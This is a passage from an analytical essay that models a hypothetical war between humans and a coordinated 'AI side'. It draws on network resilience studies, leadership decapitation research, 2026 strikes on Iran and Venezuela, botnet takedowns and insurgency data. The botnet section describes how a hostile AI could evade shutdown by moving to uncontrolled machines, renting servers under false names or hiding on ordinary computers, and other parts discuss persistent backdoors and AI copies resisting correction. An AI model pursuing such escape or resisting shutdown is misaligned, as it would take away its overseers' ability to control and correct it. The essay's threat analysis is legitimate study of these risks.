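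Baran measured survival by the share of stations that were both undamaged and still in contact with the largest surviving group. He ignored smaller groups because they couldn't act together with the rest. Destroying the hub of a centralised network reduces this share to almost zero, even though every other station is undamaged.

He also simulated attacks on a mesh of 324 stations and found that it needed few spare links. With about three times the minimum number of links required to join all the stations, it survived very heavy attacks and lost hardly any stations beyond those the weapons destroyed. But beyond a certain level of attack, the mesh quickly fell apart.

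Splitting a mesh in two takes many weapons because the attacker has to cut every link between the halves. In Baran's example there are 32 such links, and each weapon has a 50% chance of destroying its target. If the attacker aims nine weapons at each link, the chance that all nine fail against a given link is 1 in 512. The chance of cutting all 32 links is therefore (511/512)^32, or about 94%, and the attack takes 288 weapons. Even if it succeeds, each half still contains nearly half the stations, and a hidden reserve command could carry on from there.

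Many real networks have hubs that nobody planned. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes (connection points) and 20,000 links. In one, most nodes had a similar number of links. In the other, new nodes tended to attach themselves to nodes that were already well connected, so a few became hubs. The researchers removed nodes at random or in order of how many links they had, and recorded when each network broke into small fragments. They did the same with a map of the internet:

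| Network | Random removal | Most connected nodes first |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly linked | Breaks up at about 28% | Breaks up at about 28% |
| Hub-heavy | Shrinks slowly, with no sudden break | Breaks up at about 18% |
| Map of the internet | Stays largely connected at high rates of loss | Breaks up at about 3% |

Random failures hardly affect a hub-heavy network because they mostly hit nodes with only one or two links. When 5% of the nodes failed at random, messages between the others needed no more steps than before, but losing the best-connected 5% doubled the average number of steps. On the map of the internet, which had 6,209 nodes, losing the best-connected 2.5%, or about 155 nodes, more than tripled the average.

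A side with a few hubs could therefore go through years of accidents without serious trouble and still collapse when an informed enemy attacked it, so its peacetime reliability would be poor evidence of how it would perform in war.

The enemy would have to know which nodes to hit, though, and counting links may not be enough to identify them. According to *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, a node can have many links without holding the network together, and the internet's routers may not depend on hubs in the way Albert and colleagues suggested. A machine that connects a thousand homes to the internet has more links than one that joins two continents, but destroying the first machine cuts off only those homes.

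### Killing or capturing leaders

In these models, lost nodes are never replaced, but an organisation can appoint a new leader. Decapitation (trying to defeat an organisation by killing, capturing or cutting off its leaders) may therefore fail even when the leader is a hub.

The political scientist Jenna Jordan found in 2009 that it usually failed against terrorist groups. Two later studies found that it often helped: Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, looked at insurgents, and Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, looked at terrorists. The three used different samples and comparisons:

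| Study | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2009 | 298 cases of leaders killed or captured | Groups that lost leaders and groups that didn't | 17% of cases succeeded, and groups that kept their leaders collapsed more often |
| Johnston | 118 attempts on top leaders, from a sample of 90 campaigns, 1975–2003 | Successful and failed attempts | After a success, the war was 27 percentage points more likely to end that year, and the government 32 points more likely to win |
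| Price | 207 groups, 1970–2008 | A group's risk of ending with and without the loss of a leader | Groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end |

Part of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counted as success. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, Jordan counted an attack on a leader as a success only if the group was inactive for two years afterwards. Price thinks this is too strict, and compares it to rejecting chemotherapy because of its short-term side effects. In his data, 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years, but 93 had ended by 2008. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, replies that if a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else may have ended it.

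The studies also compare groups differently. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports Jordan's finding that 70% of the groups that never lost a leader in this way collapsed, a higher rate than among the others. She took this as a sign that decapitation might even prolong a group's life. But the same pattern could arise if losing a leader had no effect. If governments caught the leader of one group in ten each year, a group that fell apart after a year would probably never have lost its leader, whereas a group that lasted 20 years would have an 88% chance of having lost one. The groups that lost leaders would then look unusually durable because governments had more time to catch the leaders of long-lived groups. Price reduces this problem with a method from medical research that compares the risk of ending among groups of the same age.

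The opposite risk is that governments catch leaders mainly when they are already winning. Johnston deals with this by comparing successful attempts with failures, because luck often decides between them. In 1916 an American team poisoned the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa's coffee, but he drank at least half of it and became only slightly ill. If chance decides which leaders survive, a difference in what happens afterwards probably comes from the loss of the leader. Of the 118 attempts, 46 succeeded. Wars in the sample had about a 9% chance of ending in any given year, so an increase of 27 points is large. Johnston still thinks that decapitation works best as part of a wider campaign. Jordan objects that his data stop in 2003 and so leave out many later strikes that didn't destroy the group.

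Jordan and Price agree that losing a leader matters less to old organisations. Price estimates that it makes a group in its first year almost nine times as likely to end, but that the effect is about half as large after ten years and may disappear after about 20. Jordan also found little effect beyond 20 years. According to an NDU Press review (2023) of her later book, Hamas's leadership survived 81 attempts to target it, helped by its bureaucracy, social services and community support.

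Price argues that decapitation works only if leaders are important to the group and hard to replace. He thinks both are true of terrorist groups because they are secretive and depend on their leaders to interpret the cause. Jordan answers that many groups develop rules and routines that make succession easier, and that decentralised groups cope better with losing a leader.

An AI side could make its leader very important and still very easy to replace. Price found that groups were also more likely to end after a leader resigned or the members forced one out, so part of the damage may come just from having a different person in charge. A restored copy of a leading model would have the same abilities and aims as the original, lacking only what the original had learned since the last backup. Destroying the running copy would therefore probably achieve much less than killing a human commander.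 But a human successor sometimes abandons a failing strategy, whereas a restored copy might need new information to do so.

### Iran and Venezuela in 2026

States usually have more deputies and stronger institutions than terrorist groups do. Johnston cites the political scientist Robert Pape's 1996 claim that targeting leaders had never succeeded in coercing a state at war. Iran provided a severe test on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They also killed the defence minister, the army chief of staff and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, a powerful force separate from the regular army.

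Five days later, The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* reported that the state had not collapsed and that Iran had spent days firing drones and missiles across the Middle East. Iran had prepared for such a strike since the mid-2000s, after watching the United States invade Iraq. Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led the Guards from 2007 to 2019, divided military command among 31 provincial units that could each keep fighting if the others were destroyed. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that units were acting on "general instructions given to them in advance".

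Dispersal may not be the only reason the state survived, and Araghchi had a motive to praise the plan. Iran's constitution also provides that when the supreme leader dies, a council of the president, the head of the judiciary and a senior cleric takes over until an assembly of clerics chooses a replacement. A highly centralised state with capable deputies might have survived in the same way.

The timing helps somewhat to separate these explanations. Attacks continued in the first hours and days, even with so many commanders dead, which fits well with standing orders to local units. Succession and ordinary bureaucracy better explain the survival of ministries, courts and police, because a plan for dividing up military command does little to keep a ministry running. We can't tell from a single case whether either would have been enough alone.

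On 3 January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over and most of the government stayed in place, but it began to cooperate with Washington rather than fight a war on his behalf. Venezuela and Iran differ in too many ways for this contrast to prove that dispersal kept Iran fighting, but it suggests that an orderly succession alone doesn't explain it.

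An enemy may gain as much from changing what an organisation does as from destroying it. Rodríguez could choose a different course from Maduro because she was a different person in a different position. If an enemy captured a leading AI model, its copies would be less likely to change course, so the enemy would have little reason to expect a more cooperative successor.

Dispersal has drawbacks. Araghchi described Iran's units as "independent and somewhat isolated". A unit acting on old instructions may not know that the plan has changed, and its government may struggle to stop it. Iranian attacks on Gulf states that had lobbied for peace talks left Iran diplomatically isolated, although it isn't clear whether local commanders or the leadership chose those targets.

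Iran's allies were also less coordinated than before. During the Gaza war, armed groups from several countries had met in Lebanon to agree on targets and timing. In the first days of the 2026 war, a source close to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, told The National that there was no central command room, only a "shared understanding". Hezbollah was fighting a full-scale war, groups in Iraq had claimed some attacks, and the Houthis in Yemen had not joined in. This fits Johnston's argument that small units with little contact struggle to organise large, sophisticated operations. Dispersal did not protect Iran's weapons either, and by the fifth day the US defence secretary said that Iran's navy was "no more".

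Copies of one AI model would start with an advantage over Iran's provincial commanders, because each carries all the aims and skills that training gave it. These amount to far more detailed standing instructions than any general could write. If two copies lost contact, each could often guess what the other would do, as long as both knew the same facts. But neither would know what the other had seen, or how much fuel or ammunition it had used.

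Computer engineers have a similar problem when a network breaks into parts that can't communicate. If each part restores its own copy of the leading model on the assumption that the centre has failed, two leaders may send the same reserves to different places. A standard remedy is to let a part act only if it contains more than half of the original sites, because two separate parts can't both have a majority. With five sites, a group of three carries on and a group of two waits. But if an attack destroys one site and leaves the others in two pairs, neither pair can act. Letting every part act independently, as Iran did, avoids this paralysis but leads to some conflicting decisions.

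### What is hard to replace

A leading model is only one possible centre of an AI side. The others are more difficult to restore:

| Possible centre | What the side loses with it | How it could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model | Overall direction, and anything learned since the last backup | Start another copy |
| Signing keys | The ability to send updates that the copies will accept | Use a spare key, or install a new public key on every machine |
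| Data centres | The hardware on which the copies run | Move to other sites, or build new ones and fill them with scarce chips |
| Power supply | The use of hardware that may itself be undamaged | Switch to generators and other lines while repairs go on |

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a one-terabyte drive small enough to put in a pocket. Running it would take about 1,000 gigabytes of fast memory, so each running copy would need several of the specialised chips used in data centres. A side with no hardware to run the model could not use its backups, however many it had.

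In Shulman's example of a war between superorganisms, the survivors could regrow quickly because they captured hardware and built more. A side that had lost its chip factories as well as its data centres could make new copies only as fast as it could find machines to run them, however quickly it could copy the software.

The side could spread its hardware out in advance. If its enemy can destroy eight sites, it would lose 80% of its capacity with ten equal data centres, but only 0.8% with 1,000 small ones. But small sites are more expensive to guard and supply, and they may all depend on the same few power lines. They are also better for running finished models than for training new ones, because training the largest models usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. An enemy that destroyed only the few largest sites might leave most of the copies running but stop the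 side from training replacements. Losing the ability to train would matter most if poisoned training data had corrupted the existing model and every backup of it.

Signing keys present a different problem, because the side has to prevent both loss and theft. If it keeps the key in one place, a single bomb could stop all updates. The copies would still work, but the side could no longer repair them through the normal channel. If it keeps the key in five places, an enemy would have to destroy all five to stop updates, but could forge updates after breaking into any one of them.

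Cryptographers can divide a key among several holders so that only a certain number of them together can produce a signature. The choice of that number moves the risk from one danger to the other:

| Holders needed to sign, out of five | Holders an enemy must destroy to stop updates | Holders it must capture to forge them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring three of the five holders is a reasonable compromise against an enemy that might try either attack. But if all five are copies of the same model, that model is a single point of failure even though the key has no physical one, because a message that persuades one copy to approve a malicious update may persuade the other four.

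### Error correction, and an enemy that makes errors on purpose

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Shulman wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel, makes the most detailed case that an organisation run by AI could outlast any loss of its parts. It argues that human-level AI would make it possible to preserve a set of goals, and an institution pursuing them, for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Past authoritarian governments often changed direction when a leader died. AI systems need not age, and accidents or assassinations would not remove them if the institution stored copies in many places.

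The argument begins with digital error correction, which protects information by storing more of it than strictly necessary. In the simplest version, a computer keeps several copies of each bit (a 0 or a 1) and takes the majority value. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

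If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies has about one chance in 3,400 of giving the wrong bit. With five copies the chance is about one in 100,000, and with seven about one in 3 million. More efficient codes achieve very low error rates without storing the whole message several times.

A similar method protects calculations. The computer performs each step several times on different hardware and passes on the most common result. The number of repetitions per step has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps to keep the overall risk constant, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs roughly twice as many repetitions per step as one with a million. To guard against larger accidents, such as an earthquake that destroys a data centre, the institution keeps copies in distant places and replaces any it loses.

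All of this assumes that errors are largely independent. Extra copies don't help against a failure that corrupts them all at once. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges this limit, giving the example of a meteor that hits a whole computer. It concludes that with enough redundancy, only a global catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy the institution.

In a war, intelligent action is the main danger. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman deal with hostile people by assuming that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It can then build far more loyal AI systems than there are possible rebels, and watch people closely enough to stop anyone from making dangerous weapons or computer viruses. This assumption is sensible for their question of how long a victor could stay in power, but it leaves open whether an AI side could survive the conflict that made it dominant, when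 its enemies still had armies and laboratories.

They have some doubts even about the victor. Their main uncertainty about outside threats is cybersecurity, because some hacks might cause worldwide problems under centralised power but not in a more decentralised world. They also recognise that relying on one central interpreter of the institution's goals creates a single point of failure, and suggest having several interpreters, which would settle their disagreements before the rest of the institution acted.

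Error correction also preserves a file's faults, so a backdoor in the stored model would still be there a million years later. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes resetting AI systems often to a tested state and taking majority votes among systems with slightly different backgrounds, to stop their goals from changing. Voting would remove random mistakes, but not those that similar models tend to share.

Backups can also add a weakness, because each one is another place where a thief could steal a copy to experiment on. Encryption would make a stolen file useless without the key, but the side would then have to keep that key both safe and available, which is the same problem it has with its signing keys.

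### Botnets and off switches

Criminals have already built large software networks that other people try to shut down. These networks, called botnets, are made up of hijacked computers whose owners often haven't noticed. In a centrally run botnet, the criminals control the hijacked machines through a set of servers. In January 2021, police in several countries jointly took over the servers of Emotet, one of the largest such botnets, and the hijacked machines began connecting to police servers instead. That April, the police used the botnet's own update channel to send the machines a program that removed Emotet.

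Gameover Zeus was harder to stop because it was peer-to-peer. Each hijacked machine kept a list of others and passed messages along, so the police couldn't end it by seizing one set of servers. When the FBI and its partners acted against it in 2014, it contained at least several hundred thousand machines. The investigators filled the machines' lists with false addresses, which cut the machines off from each other and from the criminals. They also had to block a backup system that let the machines look for new instructions on the web.

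Gameover Zeus was much less centralised than Emotet, but just as uniform. Its peer-to-peer design made the operation more complicated, but the investigators could still use one method against every machine, because they all ran the same program and accepted false addresses in the same way.

Emotet reappeared in November 2021, about ten months after police took over its servers, because people who knew how to run it were still free and could infect new machines. Shutting down a hostile AI system might likewise give humans only a limited time to find its remaining backups and hardware. A system that still had both could recover much faster than a criminal gang.

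Today's commercial AI services are closer to Emotet than to Gameover Zeus, except that their owners cooperate with governments. The two Anthropic models that went offline after the US government's order in June 2026 stayed off for more than two weeks. The government knew whom to instruct, and the company obeyed. Because the company controlled the machines that ran its customers' copies, no one had to hunt for servers or trick the models.

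A hostile system might remove each of those conditions. Like the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario, it could move to machines the company didn't control. It might rent servers under false names, or operate from a country that refused to act. A government would then have no company to send an order to, and switching off the known data centres would stop only the copies inside them.

Escaping in this way would also limit what the system could do. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example needs about 1,000 gigabytes of fast memory, so it would take about 32 laptops with 32 gigabytes each to hold it. The laptops would have to exchange data over ordinary internet connections for every word the model produced, which would make it very slow. A system hiding on ordinary computers would therefore probably have to use smaller, less capable models. Running its best model at full speed would require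 large machines, which are difficult to hide because they need so much power and cooling.

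## What decentralised insurgencies show

Dispersal might help humans as much as it would help an AI side. In the twentieth century, several well-equipped armies failed to defeat insurgents who had fewer weapons and were often more loosely organised. France gave up Algeria in 1962, and American troops left Vietnam in 1973. If scattered fighters could outlast such well-ordered armies, scattered humans might also outlast a better-equipped and better-coordinated AI side.

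Researchers explain these defeats in several ways, and they disagree about whether loose organisation helped the insurgents or held them back. They were writing about wars between people, so any application to AI is an inference.

### Unequal stakes

France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only 15,000. After 1946 the Vietnamese turned to guerrilla warfare, in which small groups strike and withdraw, and by 1954 a French force of nearly 200,000 had lost. An American force of half a million later withdrew. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, asks how industrial powers could fail with armies so much larger than they had once needed.

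Mack points out that the insurgents couldn't invade France or the United States, so losing never threatened either country's survival. The war was total for the Vietnamese, because a foreign army was in their country, but limited for the foreign power. A government fighting a limited war has to compete for money and soldiers with everything else its people want. Even at the peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam amounted to less than a quarter of one per cent of the US population. As casualties and taxes rise without a victory, opponents of the war gain support, the quarrel itself starts to harm the country, and eventually the government gives up. The insurgents only have to survive and keep inflicting casualties and expense.

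On this account, battles matter mainly through their effect on politics at home. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved only 3% of France's forces in Indochina, but it destroyed the government's will to continue. In Algeria, the French army crushed the rebels' organisation in Algiers, yet France left within four years, partly because the army's use of torture turned people in France against the war.

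Mack's exceptions may be more relevant to AI than his main cases. The Soviet Union quickly crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968, where it thought its own security was at stake. Mack also expected settler governments, such as the white minority government in Rhodesia, to be more formidable than a much stronger foreign power, because settlers had nowhere to withdraw to and so almost nothing would restrain their use of force. The minority governments of Rhodesia and South Africa eventually gave up power, in 1980 and 1994, so such opponents can be beaten. But Mack reasoned from a handful of wars, which he considered too few for statistical tests.

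### Mismatched strategies

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, doubts that unequal stakes are enough to explain why weak sides win. He argues that powerful states often fight distant wars as if their survival depended on them. Mack's theory, which rests on unequal stakes, also doesn't explain why weak sides have won more often over time, even when the gap in power was similar.

He proposes that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies fit together. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, and an indirect one aims to break its will. The weak side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare. The strong side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, above all by harming civilians. He predicts these results:

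| | Weak side defends directly | Weak side fights as guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong side attacks enemy forces** | Strong side wins | Weak side wins |
| **Strong side uses barbarism** | Weak side wins | Strong side wins |

The strong side should win quickly when both sides use the same kind of strategy, because nothing offsets its power. If their strategies differ, the weak side avoids the full force of that power and the war drags on. This explanation still relies partly on Mack's, because leaders who expected a quick victory then come under pressure at home.

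Arreguín-Toft tested this on about 170 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. He measured power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces, and halved the stronger side's total because great powers have other commitments. Strong sides won 76% of the wars in which the two sides' strategies matched, while weak sides won 63% of the wars in which the strategies differed. Mismatched wars also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years compared with 2.7. They rose from about 6% of the wars in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22% after 1950, which may help explain why weak sides now win more often.

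His percentages for each period imply that only about 22 of the wars were mismatched, so the 63% represents roughly 14 victories. He also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. That is reasonable for judging whether a great power got what it wanted, but a stalemate with an AI side might leave humans alive without giving them back control.

Guerrillas also depend on conditions they can't always create. They need a sanctuary, such as mountains, forests or a friendly country across the border, and local people who give them information, supplies and recruits. Because they can't defend their families and farms, they also need an enemy that shows some restraint. In 1900 the Boers, who were fighting the British in South Africa, decided to keep fighting as guerrillas partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. The British then held Boer families in concentration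 camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers lost.

Insurgents can also lose their sanctuary. Between 1830 and 1859, Muslim fighters in the Caucasus attacked Russian columns from the beech forests of Chechnya and then retreated into them. The Russians cut down nearly all the trees, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed the mountain strongholds, and the resistance soon collapsed.

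### Information and networks

Mechanisation may have made armies worse at finding insurgents. Soldiers who travel in armoured vehicles and get their food from distant bases have little contact with local people. They struggle to tell fighters from civilians, so they can't reward or punish the right people, and their mistakes may create new enemies. Political scientists who compared 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 found that more mechanised armies were more likely to lose, as were occupying armies and those whose opponents had outside support.

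The effect of mechanisation is hard to isolate because armies mechanised in the same century that nationalism spread and empires broke up. Van Wie and Jacob Walden examined this effect more closely using the rotation of American and British units through Iraq, and concluded that how commanders use a force matters as well as how it is equipped. Arreguín-Toft describes one way a modern army regained contact with villagers. In part of South Vietnam, US Marine platoons worked with village volunteers, secured one village at a time and patrolled outwards in widening circles.

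The American analysts John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt made a more direct case for loose organisation. In the 1990s they introduced the term "netwar" for conflicts in which groups fight as networks of small units that communicate with each other and need little central command. Such units can "swarm", converging on a target from several directions and then scattering. Arquilla and Ronfeldt argued that hierarchies have great difficulty fighting networks, and that governments would have to adopt network methods themselves. Copies of an AI could probably adopt these methods more easily than a government department, because they could share aims and information without waiting for orders. A well-ordered AI side would therefore not have to fight like a conventional army.

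### Surviving is different from winning

The largest body of evidence against loose organisation comes from RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), in which Ben Connable and Martin Libicki examined 89 insurgencies for the US Marine Corps. They classified a group as hierarchical if it had a clear chain of command and as networked if its structure was flatter and its leaders' roles were vaguer. Leaving out a few mixed or unclassified groups, RAND found these outcomes:

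| Outcome | 57 hierarchical insurgencies | 24 networked insurgencies |
|---|---|---|
| Insurgents won | 20 (35%) | 3 (13%) |
| Mixed, such as a settlement | 11 (19%) | 7 (29%) |
| Ongoing or inconclusive | 8 (14%) | 7 (29%) |
| Government won | 18 (32%) | 7 (29%) |

Governments defeated hierarchical and networked insurgencies at almost the same rate, but hierarchical ones won outright nearly three times as often. Networked ones more often reached a compromise or were still fighting. This suggests that dispersal might be enough for humans to keep a resistance going against an AI side, but not to end the war on good terms.

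Only three networked insurgencies won, so a few different results would change the comparison substantially. Connable and Libicki say they could have argued for either label in many of the 89 cases, since most groups had a central core with a looser network around it. They also couldn't determine whether networks fight badly or weak groups become networks because they can't enforce a hierarchy. If weakness explains both the structure and the defeats, giving such a group a chain of command might not help.

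Some successful networks needed at least a short period of hierarchy before they could win, with Algeria as a possible exception. The Chinese revolutionary leader Mao Tse-tung planned for this. In his model, an insurgency begins as a loose movement, forms organised guerrilla bands, and finally becomes a conventional army. The transition is dangerous because an army that accepts open battle too early loses the protection of dispersal. Greek communist insurgents lost after making this change, although they were also losing their sanctuary in Yugoslavia at the time.

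Southern Thailand shows that an insurgency can be hard to destroy and still have little chance of winning. Two hierarchical groups of Malay Muslim insurgents, active since the 1960s, formed a loose coalition with a splinter group in the 1980s. The Thai government persuaded Malaysia to deny them sanctuary, and within a few years all three were no longer serious military organisations. But the government did little about the poverty and resentment behind the revolt, which broke out again in about 2001, this time fought by scattered, independent cells. Connable and Libicki thought the cells could achieve little more than "sustained chaos" without a central hierarchy, but that the government would find them very hard to dismantle.

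A dispersed insurgency may not even survive. The Tupamaros, an urban group in Uruguay, were organised into columns of 30 to 50 people, each divided into cells of five to ten. Every column could gather intelligence, find supplies and carry out attacks independently, so one surviving column could in theory rebuild the whole movement. But the security services dismantled the network in a fairly short campaign and imprisoned most of its leaders.

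Vietnam, the best-known victory over a powerful army, is weak evidence that disorganised or poorly equipped fighters are strong. The guerrillas in the south had the support of North Vietnam, a centralised state with a regular army. Between 1964 and 1975, China supplied about 1.9 million small arms and 560 tanks, and the Soviet Union sent aircraft and air defences. Connable and Libicki think that without this help the North could at best have sustained an insurgency, perhaps a low-level one.

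In *Networks of Rebellion* (2014), a study of armed groups mainly in South and Southeast Asia, the political scientist Paul Staniland argues that a group holds together best when its leaders trusted one another before the war and had close ties to local communities. Such a group can build a unified command that local fighters obey. Local factions tend to act independently when the leaders have few ties to one another. A government can do lasting damage by removing leaders who have few ties to the villages. Central command therefore depends partly on the trust within personal networks.

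Illegal networks find that trust hard to extend. In *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones (2008) draw on research into underground movements, insurgencies and organised crime to argue that secret networks are often less adaptable and resilient than their reputation suggests, and that the terrorist group al-Qaida may be less threatening than many people thought. Members are far apart, have to hide from the authorities and may not know whom to trust, so they struggle to act together. A University of Cambridge article on Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's research adds that groups without central leaders have difficulty making complex decisions, such as how to divide resources and when to use violence.

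Al-Qaida's later history partly supports this view. According to CTC Sentinel (2025), a terrorism journal published at the US Military Academy, the group is highly decentralised and has deeper roots in Africa than at almost any time in its history, despite being one of the world's most hunted organisations. Yet many analysts consider it a less immediate threat outside its own regions than the rival Islamic State. It has survived for decades since the 2001 attacks but has not achieved its larger aims.

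Human resistance groups would face the same difficulties, and an AI side could make them worse by faking voices or messages from trusted leaders. On this evidence, order helps insurgents as well as the armies they fight. A resistance would probably need a good deal of order itself to defeat an AI side and not just survive it.

### An opponent that can't go home

Mack's explanation applies only when the insurgents' opponent can withdraw and survive. An AI side whose data centres, power stations and factories stood among the people it was fighting would have nowhere to withdraw to, so it would be more like the settlers Mack describes than like the United States in Vietnam.

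Humans could attack what an AI side needed to survive, which the Vietnamese could never do to the United States. That would give humans a chance of winning by force, but it would also give the AI side a reason to commit everything it had. If it put a tenth of its copies into the war, its deployment would be at least 40 times as large, relative to its size, as the American deployment in 1968.

Some AI sides might still give up territory. One might work for a distant government, or have goals that required only part of the world's resources. Even a perfectly united side could decide that holding a region took more resources than it was worth. But humans would have to make the region not worth holding, whereas the insurgents in Mack's cases only had to turn the occupying country's public against the occupation.

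An AI side might face no public opposition to casualties, because the copies in Shulman's superorganism accept their own deletion and backups would preserve most of what each one knew. Equipment losses would still matter, because machines take time and materials to replace. Suppose the AI side has 10,000 combat drones and builds 1,000 a month. If humans destroy 800 a month, the fleet grows to 12,400 in a year. If they destroy 1,500 a month, it falls to 4,000 in a year and to nothing in 20 months. Either rate of loss might discourage a human public, but only the second would defeat the AI side.

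Time might therefore favour the AI side. In the wars that Mack and Arreguín-Toft studied, delay helped the weak because the strong side's political will to fight weakened. An AI side that kept building factories would grow stronger while the resistance only survived. Delay would still give humans more time to look for a flaw that the AI systems share, and to put political pressure on any governments, companies or workers that the AI side relied on.

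### Sanctuary and supplies

A worldwide conflict would also leave humans without an outside ally. In RAND's data, the insurgencies that ended in a clear victory for one side divide up as follows:

| Outside support for the insurgents | Insurgents won | Government won |
|---|---|---|
| From a state, without ending | 19 | 3 |
| From a state, but it ended | 2 | 8 |
| From non-state groups only | 4 | 5 |
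| None | 1 | 12 |

The table probably exaggerates the effect of support, because foreign governments may prefer to back likely winners and abandon groups already losing. Arreguín-Toft found that even weak sides without outside help were three times as likely to win when the two sides' strategies were mismatched as when they matched. Of the 22 insurgencies in RAND's data that had no outside support, ten had not been defeated, counting those that were unfinished or had mixed outcomes. As with networks, isolation seems to hinder winning more than surviving.

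If the AI side controlled only some countries, the others could supply resistance groups and shelter their leaders, but they would have to keep doing so. At least a dozen governments helped UNITA, an Angolan insurgent group, at various times, but none committed fully, and UNITA never took power.

Physical hiding places might protect people less well than they used to. Forests and mountains hid fighters from soldiers on foot, but drones with heat sensors can search large areas for long periods. Cities offer crowds to hide in, but insurgents have a worse record in urbanised countries. RAND found that they won 19 of the 27 decided conflicts in countries where less than 40% of people lived in towns and cities, and seven of 27 in more urban ones. Richer, more urban countries usually have stronger governments, which may explain part of the difference. More than half of the world's people now live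 in urban areas, so a global resistance could not consist mainly of people in remote mountain villages.

### Violence and information

Restraint towards civilians might be the most important of these conditions, and humans could not count on an AI side to show it. On Arreguín-Toft's theory, a strong side can defeat guerrillas by attacking the people and destroying the places they depend on. Human armies that do this risk opposition at home and intervention from abroad. An AI side that had no public of its own and was already fighting every country would face neither risk.

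The AI might have other reasons to hold back. Its training could have left it unwilling to harm civilians even while it disobeyed governments. It might also need people to mine metals, repair power lines and build machines that its robots couldn't yet build. Killing or imprisoning those people would damage its economy, and they could resist by striking or working slowly. They would lose this protection as robots took over their jobs.

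An AI side would probably be better than a foreign army at learning about the population. Its copies could speak every local language, search millions of messages, recognise faces on cameras and share what they learned with each other. Soldiers in armoured vehicles may drive through a village for months without learning who in it supports the insurgents. The disadvantage of mechanised armies would therefore not necessarily apply to an AI side.

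Much would depend on whether people kept using devices that the AI side could monitor. If they met in person and carried messages by hand, the AI side would need informers, and hostile communities might refuse to help. People could also give it false information, which might mislead most of its copies at once, as the false commentary did in the market experiment by Ross and colleagues.

### Supply lines

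Whatever its goals, an AI side would probably face one of the difficulties that occupying armies face. Mack describes Mao's argument that an army exposes each unit if it spreads out to control territory, and leaves other places unguarded if it concentrates. An AI side would have to protect power lines, fuel, cooling water, chip factories and the roads between them. Suppose it has 1,000 important sites and 10,000 armed robots. If it puts ten robots at each site, a band of 50 people outnumbers the guards five to one. If it puts 100 at each of the 100 most valuable sites, the other 900 have no guards.

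Numbers alone wouldn't decide such a fight. Ten robots might defeat 50 people, and fast drones could reinforce a site before the attackers finished. Building more robots would also ease the problem, whereas the United States could not send many more soldiers to Vietnam without provoking more political opposition. Still, even well-coordinated robots would need electricity, and large power stations and factories are hard to hide or move. Human fighters could damage them without winning over any voters or finding a flaw in any model, although people depend on much of the same infrastructure.

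An AI side could also be the insurgent early in a conflict, while humans still controlled most of the weapons and territory. It could hide copies in several countries, let each act on shared aims, and avoid open battle until it had grown stronger. Human governments would then be the side with long supply lines and impatient voters. The copies would be more cohesive than secret human networks usually are. But because they were so similar, a method that found one might find many of the others, much as investigators could use one technique against every machine in the Gameover Zeus botnet.

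## Failures of central planning, and whether AI would repeat them

An AI side could do itself serious harm even if no enemy found a flaw in its copies or reached its centre, because a well-ordered group can carry out a bad plan everywhere at once. Human governments have done this, and the political scientist James C. Scott argues in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that their failures follow a pattern. No government can deal with millions of people and fields one at a time, so officials record only the few features they need for taxing or planning. They then change the people and fields to fit the records, to make them easier to manage, but the features they left out cause the plans to fail.

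Simplifying is often useful. Scott's 2010 essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and four other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. These names work well for local people, but an ambulance driver from elsewhere needs to know that the accident is on Route 77.

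Other simplifications change what they measure. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, which let an assessor estimate a house's size by walking round it. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and Scott says the damage to their health lasted more than a century.

### The German forests

Scott's main example is the scientific forestry that officials in Prussia and Saxony developed between about 1765 and 1800, when they feared that wood was running short. To measure a forest, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They marked every tree with the nail for its size, and Beckmann used the number of nails left over to work out how many trees of each size the plot contained. Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size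 would yield. With tables of these figures, a forester could estimate the timber and income from a whole forest without leaving his office.

Next, the foresters planted forests that matched the tables. They cleared the underbrush, planted trees of the same age in straight rows, and reduced the number of species, often to one. They favoured Norway spruce, which was hardy, grew fast and sold well. A crew with little training could look after such a forest by following a few rules, and merchants liked the uniform logs.

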